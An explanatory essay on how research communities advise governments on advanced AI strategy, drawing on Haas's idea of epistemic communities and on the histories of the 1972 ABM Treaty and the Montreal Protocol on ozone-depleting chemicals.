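# How research communities help governments choose strategies for advanced AI

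## Research communities and the decisions governments face

Research communities are the researchers and institutions, in universities, companies, think tanks and government, that work on a common set of questions. Governments depend on them heavily for advice about advanced AI, meaning today's most capable general-purpose AI systems and the more capable ones likely to follow. Heads of government and ministers must choose a strategy, an overall plan for what the country builds, restricts, shares and negotiates, but they seldom have the training to judge the technology themselves. Governments faced the same problem with nuclear weapons, the ozone layer and genetic engineering. Knowledge of advanced AI, however, sits largely with the private companies that build most of it, whereas governments ran the nuclear laboratories.

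The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that governments requested at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, spends a good part of its length on the consequences of developers knowing more about their models than outsiders do. A developer knows which data went into a model, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests. Much of this stays inside the company, sometimes for good reasons such as security or protecting trade secrets. The leading companies also run internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. Outside scientists can't check the work by repeating it, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

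Officials are also short of time. The best systems improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Some current rules, for example, require developers to manage risks more carefully if the computing power used to train a model exceeds a threshold. Developers have since got better results by letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer, a technique called inference-time scaling. A model can therefore become more capable without using more computing power in training, and it may stay below the threshold. Spotting such problems takes technical staff, and Bengio and colleagues note that some public institutions struggle to build enough technical capacity to engage with AI research.

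The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. A government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Research can ease the dilemma, but it can't determine which mistake would be worse. That depends partly on how much a society values what it stands to lose, and officials have to answer for that judgement.

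### The main choices

A government can compete for the lead by helping its own developers stay ahead of foreign ones. It can restrict rivals' access to advanced chips or to the models themselves. It can regulate at home by requiring developers to test their systems, report on them or obtain a licence. It can agree limits with rivals, with each side promising not to build or use certain systems. Or it can slow or halt development, alone or with others, until researchers better understand how to control what they are building.

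Researchers have written proposals for most of these decisions. *Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023), a review of the field's literature, lists licensing regimes, temporary and permanent pauses, and bilateral and multilateral agreements.

Governments combine these choices, and the United States pursued at least three of them at once in the autumn of 2026. In late September it agreed with China to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, described an exchange of views on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (The Straits Times, *US and China should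 stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump met President Xi again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts were already naming new American curbs on AI chips as a strain on the truce that same week.

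Diplomats call official talks like these track one. Track two dialogues are unofficial talks between experts and former officials from different countries, who can try out ideas without binding their governments.

The choices also affect one another, which makes them hard to judge one at a time. Chip controls may protect a lead but make the rival less willing to negotiate. A country gives up less by slowing down if its competitors slow down too. Bengio and colleagues similarly write that the trade-off between safety measures in general and domestic progress is sharpest when a government believes other countries are not adopting comparable measures. So an official weighing a pause needs to know something about both the technology and what foreign governments believe about it.

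### Who the researchers are

The contributor list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a useful cross-section of the people who advise governments on AI. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, works at the Université de Montréal and at Mila, a Montreal research institute with close university ties. Such university groups can usually publish what they want, but few can afford to study how the largest models are trained.

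Company researchers have the opposite problem. Those at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that reviewed the draft, can examine systems that outsiders never see, but their employer has a say in what they disclose. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, supplied one of the writers and one of the senior advisers. Think tanks mostly study policy and write for policymakers. Within two weeks of the September announcement, experts at the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, were discussing practical ways to run the US-China dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

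Nine members of the report's secretariat came from the UK AI Security Institute. Such institutes are government bodies whose technical staff test AI models and advise ministers, and they exist largely to make up for a shortage of expertise within government. Chinese institutes also took part, with one writer from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, and two senior advisers from Tsinghua University.

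These groups overlap a good deal, and people move between them. Much of their work is unpublished, which is partly why Maas estimated that his review captured at best about 70% of the research on many of the field's questions. Officials who don't know people in these groups may never hear of the unpublished work.

Many of the researchers say openly that they want to influence strategy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of what AI researchers around the world agree on, expresses the hope of helping governments to "form and coordinate strategies to manage AI risks". In return, it calls for governments to set up systems through which the leading developers report evidence that researchers can use. It also acknowledges that much of the world has no part in the discussion, including an estimated 6.8 billion people who do not use generative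 AI.

### Epistemic communities, lobbies, movements and professions

Plenty of people besides researchers bring governments facts and recommendations. Political scientists have a term for the kind of expert network that interests them most, the epistemic community, and its standard definition comes from a 1992 special issue of the journal *International Organization*, *Knowledge, Power, and International Policy Coordination* (1992), edited by Peter Haas. In the opening article, *Introduction* (1992), Haas described a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. Its members may come from different disciplines and need not be natural scientists, but they have four things in common:

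- values, which give them a reason to act
- causal beliefs, about what produces the problem and which policies would change it
- notions of validity, meaning agreed standards for weighing and testing claims in their field
- a policy enterprise, a set of practical problems to which they apply their skills in the belief that people will be better off for it

A network of fisheries biologists might want future generations to have fish, believe that catching too many young fish makes a stock collapse, settle arguments with survey counts and population models, and press governments for catch limits. Without any one of these four features, the network would be a different kind of group. Haas classified similar groups roughly as follows.

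| Group | Shared values | Shared causal beliefs | Agreed knowledge base | Common policy aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interest group (lobby) or social movement | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Discipline or profession | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legislators and government agencies | No | No | No | No |

An interest group has a shared goal, but it lacks an agreed account of causes and a way to test whether its members are wrong. Haas therefore predicted that if anomalies undermined their causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, and an interest group would not. This is a good test in principle, but an official who needs advice this month can't wait to see who withdraws.

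M. J. Peterson's study of whaling, in Haas's special issue, describes all three kinds of adviser competing for influence over the same governments: whaling industry managers, cetologists (scientists who study whales) and a coalition of environmentalists. Only the cetologists counted as an epistemic community. They shaped particular decisions only in the late 1960s and early 1970s, shortly before governments adopted stricter management rules in 1974. The industry managers had more influence before then, and the environmentalists had more afterwards, in the period that led to the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling. Yet throughout these decades the cetologists had enough standing to limit governments' options. They helped keep governments from adopting the policies most favourable to whalers in the 1940s and 1950s, and later the most preservationist ones.

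Supporters of a social movement share values and often a policy aim, but they need not agree about causes or about what counts as evidence. Adler noted in *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) that the peace movement's vision of peace in the nuclear debate differed radically from that of the arms controllers, although the movement sometimes helped them.

Unlike an epistemic community, a profession lacks shared values and a shared policy aim. Economists share methods and a body of knowledge but want different things from governments. Haas therefore treated them as a profession, within which a subgroup such as the Keynesians might form an epistemic community. AI researchers as a whole also look like a profession, and it is debatable whether any subgroup of them meets the full definition of an epistemic community.

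The definition does not require the community to be right. Haas acknowledged that such a community provides knowledge its members agree on, which is not necessarily the truth. He also doubted that outsiders could evaluate the members' tests of validity, even if they accepted that such tests existed. This is awkward for an official with few technical staff, who can see fairly easily whether experts agree but will find it much harder to tell whether they are correct.

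James Sebenius, a Harvard specialist in negotiation, was less enthusiastic in the same special issue. He argued that, in negotiation terms, an epistemic community looks like a coalition of "believers" whose main interest is to grow until it can get its policy adopted. In his view, it doesn't seek material gain as a lobby does, but it still has to bargain like everyone else.

### What officials want from experts

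Haas traced the demand for such communities to two sources of uncertainty, both of which apply to AI. A state's success depends on what other states choose, and actions have many consequences that officials can estimate only in part. Officials therefore need someone to explain how a process works and what would probably happen if they intervened in it, not just raw data or guesses about a rival's intentions. Haas observed that they often ask for this help only after a crisis or shock.

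Experts can also help a government work out what its interests are. When the question of international trade in services, such as banking, first came up, most governments did not understand it or know whether an agreement would benefit them. William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaidis, also writing in the 1992 issue, argued that a community of services experts persuaded governments that these transactions were similar enough to trade in goods to be negotiated as trade, and that freer trade in services could help poor countries as well as rich ones. The experts' direct influence faded once governments knew what they wanted and domestic groups had mobilised, and power and bargaining then counted for more. If AI follows the same course, researchers will have the most influence while governments are still deciding what they want.

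Officials sometimes seek advice for reasons that have little to do with learning. They may want experts to justify a decision already made, and may blame them if it goes badly. They can also use statistics as an excuse to "wait and watch" until the problem belongs to somebody else. Haas thought that experts brought in for such reasons could still steer policy towards goals the officials did not have in mind.

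Research communities reach political actors, the people and bodies that can make or block public decisions, in several ways. Some researchers introduce new ideas or develop options for governments, while others assess evidence on scientific panels or meet foreign counterparts in track two talks. Others take government posts, or campaign publicly when private advice has no effect.

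## How an expert idea became a treaty: nuclear arms control

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which each promised not to build a nationwide defence against the other's nuclear missiles. The promise was counterintuitive because it left each country's own cities open to attack, and American experts had spent more than a decade making the case for it. In *The emergence of cooperation*, the political scientist Emanuel Adler traced the idea to a network of American strategists and scientists he regarded as an epistemic community. He described the history as a kind of evolution, in which the experts came up with the idea (innovation), the American government chose it over competing ideas (selection), it spread to the Soviet Union (diffusion), and the treaty kept it in force (retention).

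### Why a defence can make war more likely

Suppose two rivals, A and B, have 100 nuclear missiles each, and either could destroy 80 of the other's missiles on the ground in a surprise attack. If A attacks first, B can still fire its remaining 20 missiles at A's cities, causing more destruction than A's leaders would accept. So A doesn't attack, and B doesn't attack for the same reason.

Now suppose A builds a defence that can shoot down 20 missiles. The table shows how many would reach A's cities.

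| | A has no defence | A can shoot down 20 |
|---|---|---|
| B attacks first, with 100 missiles | 100 | 80 |
| B fires back after A's surprise attack, with 20 missiles | 20 | 0 |

The defence does A little good if B attacks first, but it works perfectly if A attacks first, because A has then already destroyed most of the missiles it would have to shoot down. B's leaders can work this out too, so in a crisis they might fire early for fear of losing the chance to fire at all. A's leaders, knowing that, would have a reason to fire even earlier. In calmer times, B would probably build more missiles. With 20 extra, B would have 40 left after a surprise attack, enough to get 20 past the defence, and A would have paid for a system that made it no safer than before.

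The argument applies to defending cities, not missile sites. If B protects its missiles, more of them survive an attack, so A has even less reason to attack.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the general reasoning in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted 2005). He likened two retaliatory forces to an exchange of hostages, as when ancient rulers who hated each other swapped children to keep a bargain. He argued that both sides had an interest in reducing the advantage of striking first, even if both had it, because the advantage itself made war more likely. They didn't have to trust each other to see this, and Schelling thought it might even help to admit their distrust.

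He also called the arrangement "a poor second best" to a peaceful world without weapons. It relies on leaders who can be deterred, and it does not protect the people in the cities if somebody fires by mistake.

### Innovation

Much of the groundwork came from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that worked mainly for the US Air Force. In the 1950s Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician at RAND, studied what would happen to American bombers if the Soviet Union attacked their bases first, and his team later studied the same question for missiles. These studies focused on how many weapons would survive an attack rather than how many a country owned. RAND's economists added game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. Their detached way of discussing mass death appalled many readers.

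Physicists brought technical knowledge, often from wartime laboratories such as those of the Manhattan Project, which had built the first atomic bombs. Some at first had high hopes for defence. In the early 1950s Project Charles, a study that included at least twenty physicists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), concluded that the United States could defend itself against Soviet bombers and should start at once. Hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles made it much harder to believe that such a defence would work.

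The two groups came together around 1960. That summer the American Academy of Arts and Sciences ran a study near Boston on arms control, and in the autumn its journal, *Daedalus*, published a special issue on the subject that included Schelling's essay. Adler notes that the publisher rushed out a book version early the next year, sold all 20,000 copies and had to print more, which was unheard of for such a specialised work.

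These writers separated arms control from disarmament. Most earlier proposals had treated any limit on weapons as a step towards having none. Schelling wanted to judge each measure by whether it made a first strike less tempting, and he accepted that this might sometimes require more weapons, or more expensive ones. Generals could discuss this kind of arms control without putting their own jobs at risk, and he hoped that the armed services might come to accept it.

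The idea had competitors from the beginning. William Borden had argued as early as 1946 that countries could fight and win nuclear wars, mainly by attacking military targets. Advocates of disarmament disliked any scheme that left the bombs in place. The arms controllers also disagreed among themselves. Adler describes them as several factions that agreed on enough to unite against outsiders, which raises the question of how much agreement a group needs before it counts as an epistemic community.

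Schelling also saw that the analysis could go out of date quickly. A satellite that gave warning of an attack one year might help an attacker choose targets the next. He expected experts to disagree about almost any particular measure, and thought it might be nearly impossible to get the arguments widely understood, even within governments.

### Selection

The idea entered the American government partly through a 1957 report to President Eisenhower on surviving a nuclear attack. The committee that wrote it, led by the lawyer Rowan Gaither, shared Wohlstetter's worry about the bombers and urged heavy spending on missiles and fallout shelters. But its staff director, the MIT engineer Jerome Wiesner, drew a different lesson. He later wrote, in a passage Adler quotes, that the work had convinced him that no defence effort could prevent an enormous loss of life as long as the Soviet Union was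 prepared to match it.

Wiesner could soon take this conclusion to the president. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, Eisenhower set up the President's Science Advisory Committee in the White House. Its eighteen original members included Wiesner, the physicist Hans Bethe and Herbert York, who later ran research at the Pentagon. The committee gave the president technical advice from people who did not answer to the armed services. Eisenhower was receptive. He said of nuclear war that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets".

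Under President Kennedy, the advisers took on larger roles in government. Wiesner became the president's science adviser, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, hired analysts from RAND. In 1961 Kennedy and Congress created an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which gave the subject its own officials and budget. Most senior officers still found the theory peculiar. According to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, it seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not aim at Soviet forces or defend American cities, even if it became able to do so.

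At this point the idea nearly failed. In November 1964 the Soviet Union paraded what looked like an interceptor missile, which Western analysts called Galosh, and pressure grew in Washington to build an American one. In an article that year, Wiesner and York argued against doing so, and Paul Nitze, a senior defence official, called the article "outrageous". In 1967 President Johnson approved Sentinel, a light defence with fifteen sites on the American mainland and one each in Alaska and Hawaii. Its official purpose was to stop Chinese missiles. McNamara, who thought that a full defence against the Soviet Union would only provoke a bigger Soviet arsenal, announced the decision himself.

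President Nixon replaced Sentinel in 1969 with Safeguard, which would mainly protect missile silos. By the reasoning in the example this was the less dangerous kind of defence, but scientists still went to Congress to oppose it. Herman Kahn, a strategist who supported missile defence, complained that about 90% of the scientists who normally spoke in public on defence were against it. Such public agreement can mislead, since Wohlstetter, whose studies had started the discussion, argued for Safeguard, and so did Donald Brennan, who had edited the book version of the *Daedalus* issue. The Senate approved the money that August by a single vote, as the historian James Cameron recounts in *What History Can Teach* (2020).

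Even so, much of Washington had by then adopted the arms controllers' way of thinking. Schelling told Congress in 1969 that the vulnerability of retaliatory forces had become the main test for both choosing weapons and designing agreements with Moscow. The debate over Safeguard was partly about how to apply that test.

### Diffusion

The Soviet Union also had to want the treaty, and Soviet military thinking had always treated defending the homeland as simply good. The first attempts at persuasion didn't go well. Two technical conferences met in Geneva in 1958, one in the summer on detecting nuclear tests and one in the autumn on preventing surprise attacks. Adler cites the Norwegian strategist Johan Holst, who found that the Western delegates often expected to win over the Eastern delegates by logical argument. The conference on surprise attacks ended without agreement.

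The experts on nuclear tests did better and agreed on the outline of a monitoring system. Researchers then realised that a country might muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, known as decoupling. This made the system look much less reliable than it had a year earlier. Schelling thought negotiators should expect setbacks like this every time.

Other meetings continued without official status. The Pugwash conferences, which began in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957, brought together scientists from both blocs who spoke only for themselves. A smaller Soviet-American group under the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty met for ten years from 1965. These were early examples of track two dialogue, which American and Chinese experts now use to discuss AI. At the Pugwash meeting in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, two Americans with government experience, Jack Ruina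 and Murray Gell-Mann, presented a paper on how missile defences could feed the arms race. That November, the Soviet Union displayed its Galosh missile interceptor in a parade.

The paper had no visible effect at first. RAND analysts had reported in the early 1960s that Soviet military planners had no interest in the technical approach to arms control. In June 1967, McNamara argued against missile defences directly to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin reportedly answered that defence was moral and offence immoral. But within about four years, Soviet negotiators were asking for a treaty that limited missile defences and little else.

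Soviet leaders changed their position, but it is harder to show that American experts persuaded them. Adler's evidence comes from interviews, personal communications and the memoirs of Americans who attended the meetings and could easily have overrated how persuasive they were. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the historian John Maurer notes that historians have few Soviet documents to work with. Specialists whom Adler cites disagreed about when Soviet military doctrine began to shift. One said the end of 1966, and another found signs of the shift in Soviet articles from 1964 and 1965.

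The Soviets could also have learned the idea without meeting anybody. Schelling had suggested in 1960 that if the United States explained its own military budget in terms of deterrence, it would go a long way toward conveying the philosophy to a receptive enemy. McNamara's speeches and the Senate hearings were public, and Soviet institutes read them. If that was the main channel, Pugwash mattered less than its members thought, although face-to-face meetings would still have helped Soviet scientists work out which Americans were serious.

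### Retention

The treaty turned the argument into obligations by banning nationwide missile defences. It allowed each side two limited sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. The two governments also promised not to interfere with the satellites they used to check up on each other, and set up a joint commission to deal with complaints. In 1974 they cut the allowance to one site each.

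The treaty had no end date, whereas the agreement on offensive missiles that Nixon signed at the same summit ran for only five years. The ideas behind the treaty could therefore keep influencing policy after their supporters left office. A later government that wanted a nationwide defence would have to leave the treaty or find a way round its wording, and both options had drawbacks. After President Reagan announced a large missile defence programme in 1983, American officials spent years arguing about which tests the treaty allowed.

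The treaty could still have failed. New technology could blur the categories in its text, and either side could withdraw on six months' notice.

### Would the treaty have happened without the experts?

Realists, the scholars who explain international politics by power and national interest, can account for the treaty with hardly any mention of experts. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, and each country could destroy the other whatever theorists said. Missile defences were expensive, and an attacker could overwhelm them more cheaply by adding warheads, so both governments had good reason to stop building them. Later events fit this account rather well. The United States finished its one permitted missile-defence site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and closed it within months, which suggests that it had given up little by signing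 the treaty.

Adler himself lists several Soviet motives of this kind. Soviet leaders believed the Americans were well ahead in technology. They wanted recognition as equals and better relations with the West, and they hoped to spend the savings from arms control on the civilian economy.

He answers the realists that interests depend on what people think will happen. Parity and cost could explain why both governments wanted some agreement, but they would have been about as consistent with a general freeze, or with no treaty and quiet budget cuts. They don't explain why the two sides limited defences more firmly than offences. Kosygin also knew in 1967 that missile defence was expensive and still saw no harm in it.

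This is a good reply, but it works better for the Soviet Union than for the United States. A Soviet leader who feared American technology had an obvious reason to want American interceptors banned, even without a theory of stability. It is harder to see why the United States would give up its technological lead.

Cameron attributes this mostly to the Vietnam War. Nixon wanted to use Safeguard to bargain with the Soviet Union, so that it would stop building offensive missiles. But anger at the war had grown into a wider revolt against military spending, and he saw from the one-vote margin in the Senate that new weapons programmes would be hard to get through Congress. By late 1970 the arms talks had stalled, as had his efforts on Vietnam and China, and he needed a success. In May 1971 the two governments announced that they would aim for a treaty on missile defences together with "certain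 measures" on offensive weapons.

Nixon privately shared many of the doubts of the treaty's conservative critics. A few weeks before the signing, he said that no president could risk New York to save Tel Aviv or Bonn. But after returning from Moscow, he told Congress that the agreements made both countries safer by reducing the causes of fear. Cameron describes this as Schelling's argument adapted for a larger audience.

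Most of this fits Adler's framework. Selection is a political step, and a president can choose an idea because it solves his problem in the Senate. The experts contributed a worked-out proposal that was ready when he needed one, and a respectable way to defend it. It is less clear that the idea itself persuaded senators. Cameron reports that critics attacked Nixon's system because of its cost and because they doubted it would work. A senator could vote against it on those grounds without ever having heard the argument that defending cities makes war more likely. Scientists mattered either way, because they had also supplied many of the technical objections, but part of their influence came from their engineering expertise.

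Maurer thinks successful agreements usually serve several purposes at once. Some supporters of arms control want disarmament, others want stability in Schelling's sense, and others want to keep an advantage over a dangerous rival. The ABM Treaty offered something to each group, so it probably doesn't prove that the two governments had accepted one theory.

Writing in *Foreign Affairs* in the winter of 1985, Schelling complained that arms control had "gone off the tracks" since the early 1970s. He thought negotiators haggled over numbers of weapons and ignored features such as accuracy and speed of delivery, which determine how tempting a first strike is. The 1972 agreements did not restrict these features. They also let each side fit several warheads to one missile, which could then destroy several missiles on the ground. The Nixon administration had adopted the parts of the theory that were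 politically acceptable, but it kept building the weapons that the theory warned about. As Cameron recounts, it expected to have about 3,200 such warheads by 1977, and it pressed on with a new missile, a new submarine system and a new bomber. This helped to win over the Pentagon and reassured allies who relied on American protection.

Schelling helped found the field, but his pessimism about its prospects was badly timed. In 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles, which surprised almost everybody, according to the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk (2013).

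The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended in June 2002, six months after President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave it. He argued that the Cold War was over and that the treaty stopped the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles. Defenders of the original idea can say that he had not refuted it, because it concerned two rivals who might each hope to disarm the other, not a small defence against a small arsenal. But Russia could not be sure that the defence would stay small.

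Adler was writing ten years before the treaty ended. An evolutionary account can explain its end, since an idea that suited one environment may die out in another, but an account that fits both the survival and the death of a treaty doesn't predict much. Maurer's distinction is more useful here. People who value stability tend to regard a treaty like this as permanent, while those who want an advantage will drop it once it stops providing one. The 1972 coalition had never agreed on whether the treaty was meant to provide stability or advantage.

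*Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a thesis from American University in Washington, also offers some evidence from the 1990s on what expert networks can and can't sustain. It examines how scientists and strategists supported joint American-Russian programmes on nuclear security after the Cold War. Many of the programmes looked promising but later faltered, which other writers have usually blamed on high-level politics.

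### Maas's lessons for military AI

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas used this history in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), which covers only military uses of AI. He concludes that an arms race is not inevitable, because countries can slow the spread of a weapon by building norms against it into institutions. He also argues that organised epistemic communities can be effective catalysts for arms control. The ABM Treaty is an obvious precedent, and "catalyst" seems about right because the Senate vote and the Vietnam War also played a part.

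Finally, Maas warns that many military uses of AI will probably remain prone to "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complicated, tightly connected systems eventually produce even when everybody follows the rules. He therefore considers promises of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate. A person overseeing the system may still have only seconds to recognize that its warning is wrong.

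Maas's later book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, also discusses how experts turn new ideas into global norms. According to a review, *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), his account means letting small, informal groups of like-minded participants settle the norms, even if the result is a patchwork of overlapping rules. Uppsala University (2026) published a similar suggestion for autonomous weapons, in which willing states would write a treaty without waiting for the big military powers. States did this for cluster bombs, and 111 countries have now joined that treaty. By contrast, the only two countries that mattered negotiated the ABM Treaty between themselves.

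Maas acknowledged key differences between nuclear weapons and AI. A missile defence has one purpose, and in 1972 it needed enormous radars that a satellite could photograph. AI has countless uses outside the military, and *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine. Negotiators can't ban it as a category, and an inspector can't tell from satellite images of a data centre what the software inside is for. Governments also have far more practice with nuclear agreements. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than fifty years of international monitoring and over a dozen agreements with verification requirements.

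Wiesner and York had worked on government projects and could see secret data, whereas companies now hold much of the equivalent knowledge about AI. It is also hard to name an AI research result that, like the first-strike example, a minister can follow in five minutes and that shows two rivals why the same limit would benefit them both.

The treaty came twelve years after the *Daedalus* issue. Interceptors and missiles improved in that time but remained recognisably the same kind of weapon. AI models change so quickly that if negotiators took as long, they would be writing rules for systems that nobody had used for years.

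## Acting before the harm is certain: the ozone layer and genetic engineering

In the summer of 1974, scientists published two warnings about harms that nobody had yet seen. In June the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light. In July eleven biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments in genetic engineering. The biologists had government rules within two years, mainly because they wanted to limit their own work, while Molina and Rowland wanted limits on other people's products, and a treaty took thirteen years.

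### The ozone hypothesis

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, sold well because they were cheap, didn't burn and hardly reacted with anything. The British scientist James Lovelock had already detected them in the atmosphere with an instrument he designed himself, but according to Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, he assumed they were harmless. Molina and Rowland asked where the gases ended up. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up over many years into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light knocks chlorine atoms loose. Each atom can then go through two reactions:

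- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys a molecule of ozone (O₃). The second frees the chlorine atom, which can repeat the cycle thousands of times. Because the gases persist, the damage would continue for decades after factories stopped making them. If a government waited to act until it could measure the loss, much more would already be unavoidable.

The hypothesis got little publicity until a conference of the American Chemical Society that September. Within about a year, according to NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion*, Johnson Wax, a large American maker of aerosol cans, had responded and Oregon had banned CFCs in spray cans. Federal regulators banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. These uses were easier to give up than others because people could manage without spray deodorant and companies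 had other propellants.

Then progress stalled. Companies sold more CFCs for other uses, and by 1984 world production was higher than before the aerosol bans. The forecasts also varied. At least 192 chemical reactions and 48 light-driven processes take place in the stratosphere, and most models included about 150 or fewer of them. The results depended heavily on guesses about future sales. Haas cites projections in which the harm to public health was 90% greater if emissions grew by 2.5% a year instead of 1.2%. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual ozone loss at about 16% in 1979 but at only 2% to 4% in 1984, so an official could reasonably have concluded that the problem was going away. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that promised research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs.

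### Framing the choice

Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had been falling steeply each spring. By 1984 the October average had dropped by more than a third. No model had predicted this. Chlorine was one possible explanation, but some scientists suspected changes in the winds or the solar cycle, and nobody yet had the measurements to determine the cause.

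Negotiators therefore couldn't base their case on the ozone hole. During 1986 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) brought scientists, economists and company representatives together to discuss the effects of ozone loss and the cost of preventing it. NASA and its partners published a three-volume assessment the same year, which gave governments a common account of the atmosphere but did not specify how far to cut ozone-depleting chemicals.

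Forecasts of ozone loss varied widely, so analysts at the EPA instead asked how much emissions would have to fall to stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere, which was easier to answer. Negotiators could follow the calculation without understanding the chemistry. Suppose the atmosphere holds 100 units of a CFC and loses one unit a year, while factories release seven. Freezing emissions at that level would still add six units every year. To hold the total at 100, factories would have to cut their emissions from seven units to one, or by about 86%. The EPA's own estimate for the main CFCs was roughly 85%.

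In April 1987 UNEP also gathered modellers in Würzburg, West Germany, to compare their models' results for the same set of control strategies. Until then each government had been able to quote whichever forecast suited it. With the same assumptions the models' results differed much less, and a treaty that left out some of the main CFCs became harder to defend.

The United States wanted a freeze followed by deep cuts, while the European Community preferred to cap production. Politics added to the pressure from science. Senator John Chafee had introduced bills on CFCs, and when he asked Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, whether they had helped in the talks, Benedick said they had. The Community's rotating leadership also helped. Haas notes that a committee of past, present and future chairs prepared the Community's position and could support stricter controls once Britain was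 no longer on it.

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. They agreed to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels and to halve it by 1999. Each country calculated its consumption as production plus imports, minus exports and any CFCs it had destroyed. Few companies made CFCs, so other governments could check these figures fairly easily. The members also agreed to review the limits regularly as the science developed.

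American research aircraft were still flying through the ozone hole while the diplomats met. NASA announced the first results two weeks after the signing, and in October the Harvard chemist Michael McElroy told Congress that there was no longer any reason to doubt that industrial chlorine was largely responsible for the hole. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs altogether.

Governments signed the ozone treaty before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole, although CFCs had already made the hole by the time the rules arrived. Because of that damage, two biologists writing in Think Global Health used ozone as an example of governments acting too late, as some other writers have.

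### Why industry changed its position

DuPont, the largest CFC producer, at first denied there was a problem. It had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but dropped most of the work around 1980, because nobody would pay more for a replacement while CFCs were legal. In 1986 it supported international limits and indicated that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American companies had already lost most of their aerosol business and worried that Congress would act alone, leaving foreign competitors free to keep selling CFCs.

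Political scientists often describe this as regulation forcing companies to innovate. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, accepts that this is partly true but gives companies a larger role. Technology could solve ozone depletion, and the companies controlled that technology. They could tell governments what was feasible, and the biggest stood to gain if everybody had to switch.

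The chemists' success therefore depended partly on companies having something else to sell. One family of replacements, the HFCs, did little harm to ozone but warmed the climate, according to a timeline by Bass Connections, a Duke University programme. Governments amended the Protocol in 2016 to reduce HFCs as well.

### Haas and Litfin on who persuaded whom

Haas credits the protection of the ozone layer to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials. They gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and in some cases gained control of official decision-making channels. He argues that their influence on the United States and DuPont mattered most, because it changed the situation facing other governments and companies. His account draws on more than thirty-five interviews.

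Litfin (1994), in *Ozone discourses*, thinks scientific agreement explains much less. The Americans and Europeans had the same assessment but wanted different treaties. In her account, a lot depended on "knowledge brokers", many of them at the EPA, who translated the research for policymakers and decided which question it should answer, for example by shifting the focus from ozone loss to chlorine build-up. The unexplained hole also helped the brokers by making the worst case easy to imagine. A review on the India Environment Portal describes her approach as one in which knowledge and power act on each other.

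The two explanations overlap, because some of Haas's experts were doing what Litfin calls brokering. A UCLouvain chart of Haas's community includes Rowland, Molina and Farman, but also Benedick, the chief American negotiator, and his superior at the State Department, John Negroponte. If Benedick belonged to the community, it isn't surprising that the community influenced the American position.

The timing fits Litfin's account better, because the proof came after the treaty. But Britain, which had resisted deep cuts in 1987, changed its position after the evidence improved and its expert group reported again in 1988. In March 1989 it hosted a conference that urged faster action. Haas's account fits that change better. Framing seems to have mattered most while the evidence was incomplete, and agreement among scientists seems to have mattered more once they could show the cause.

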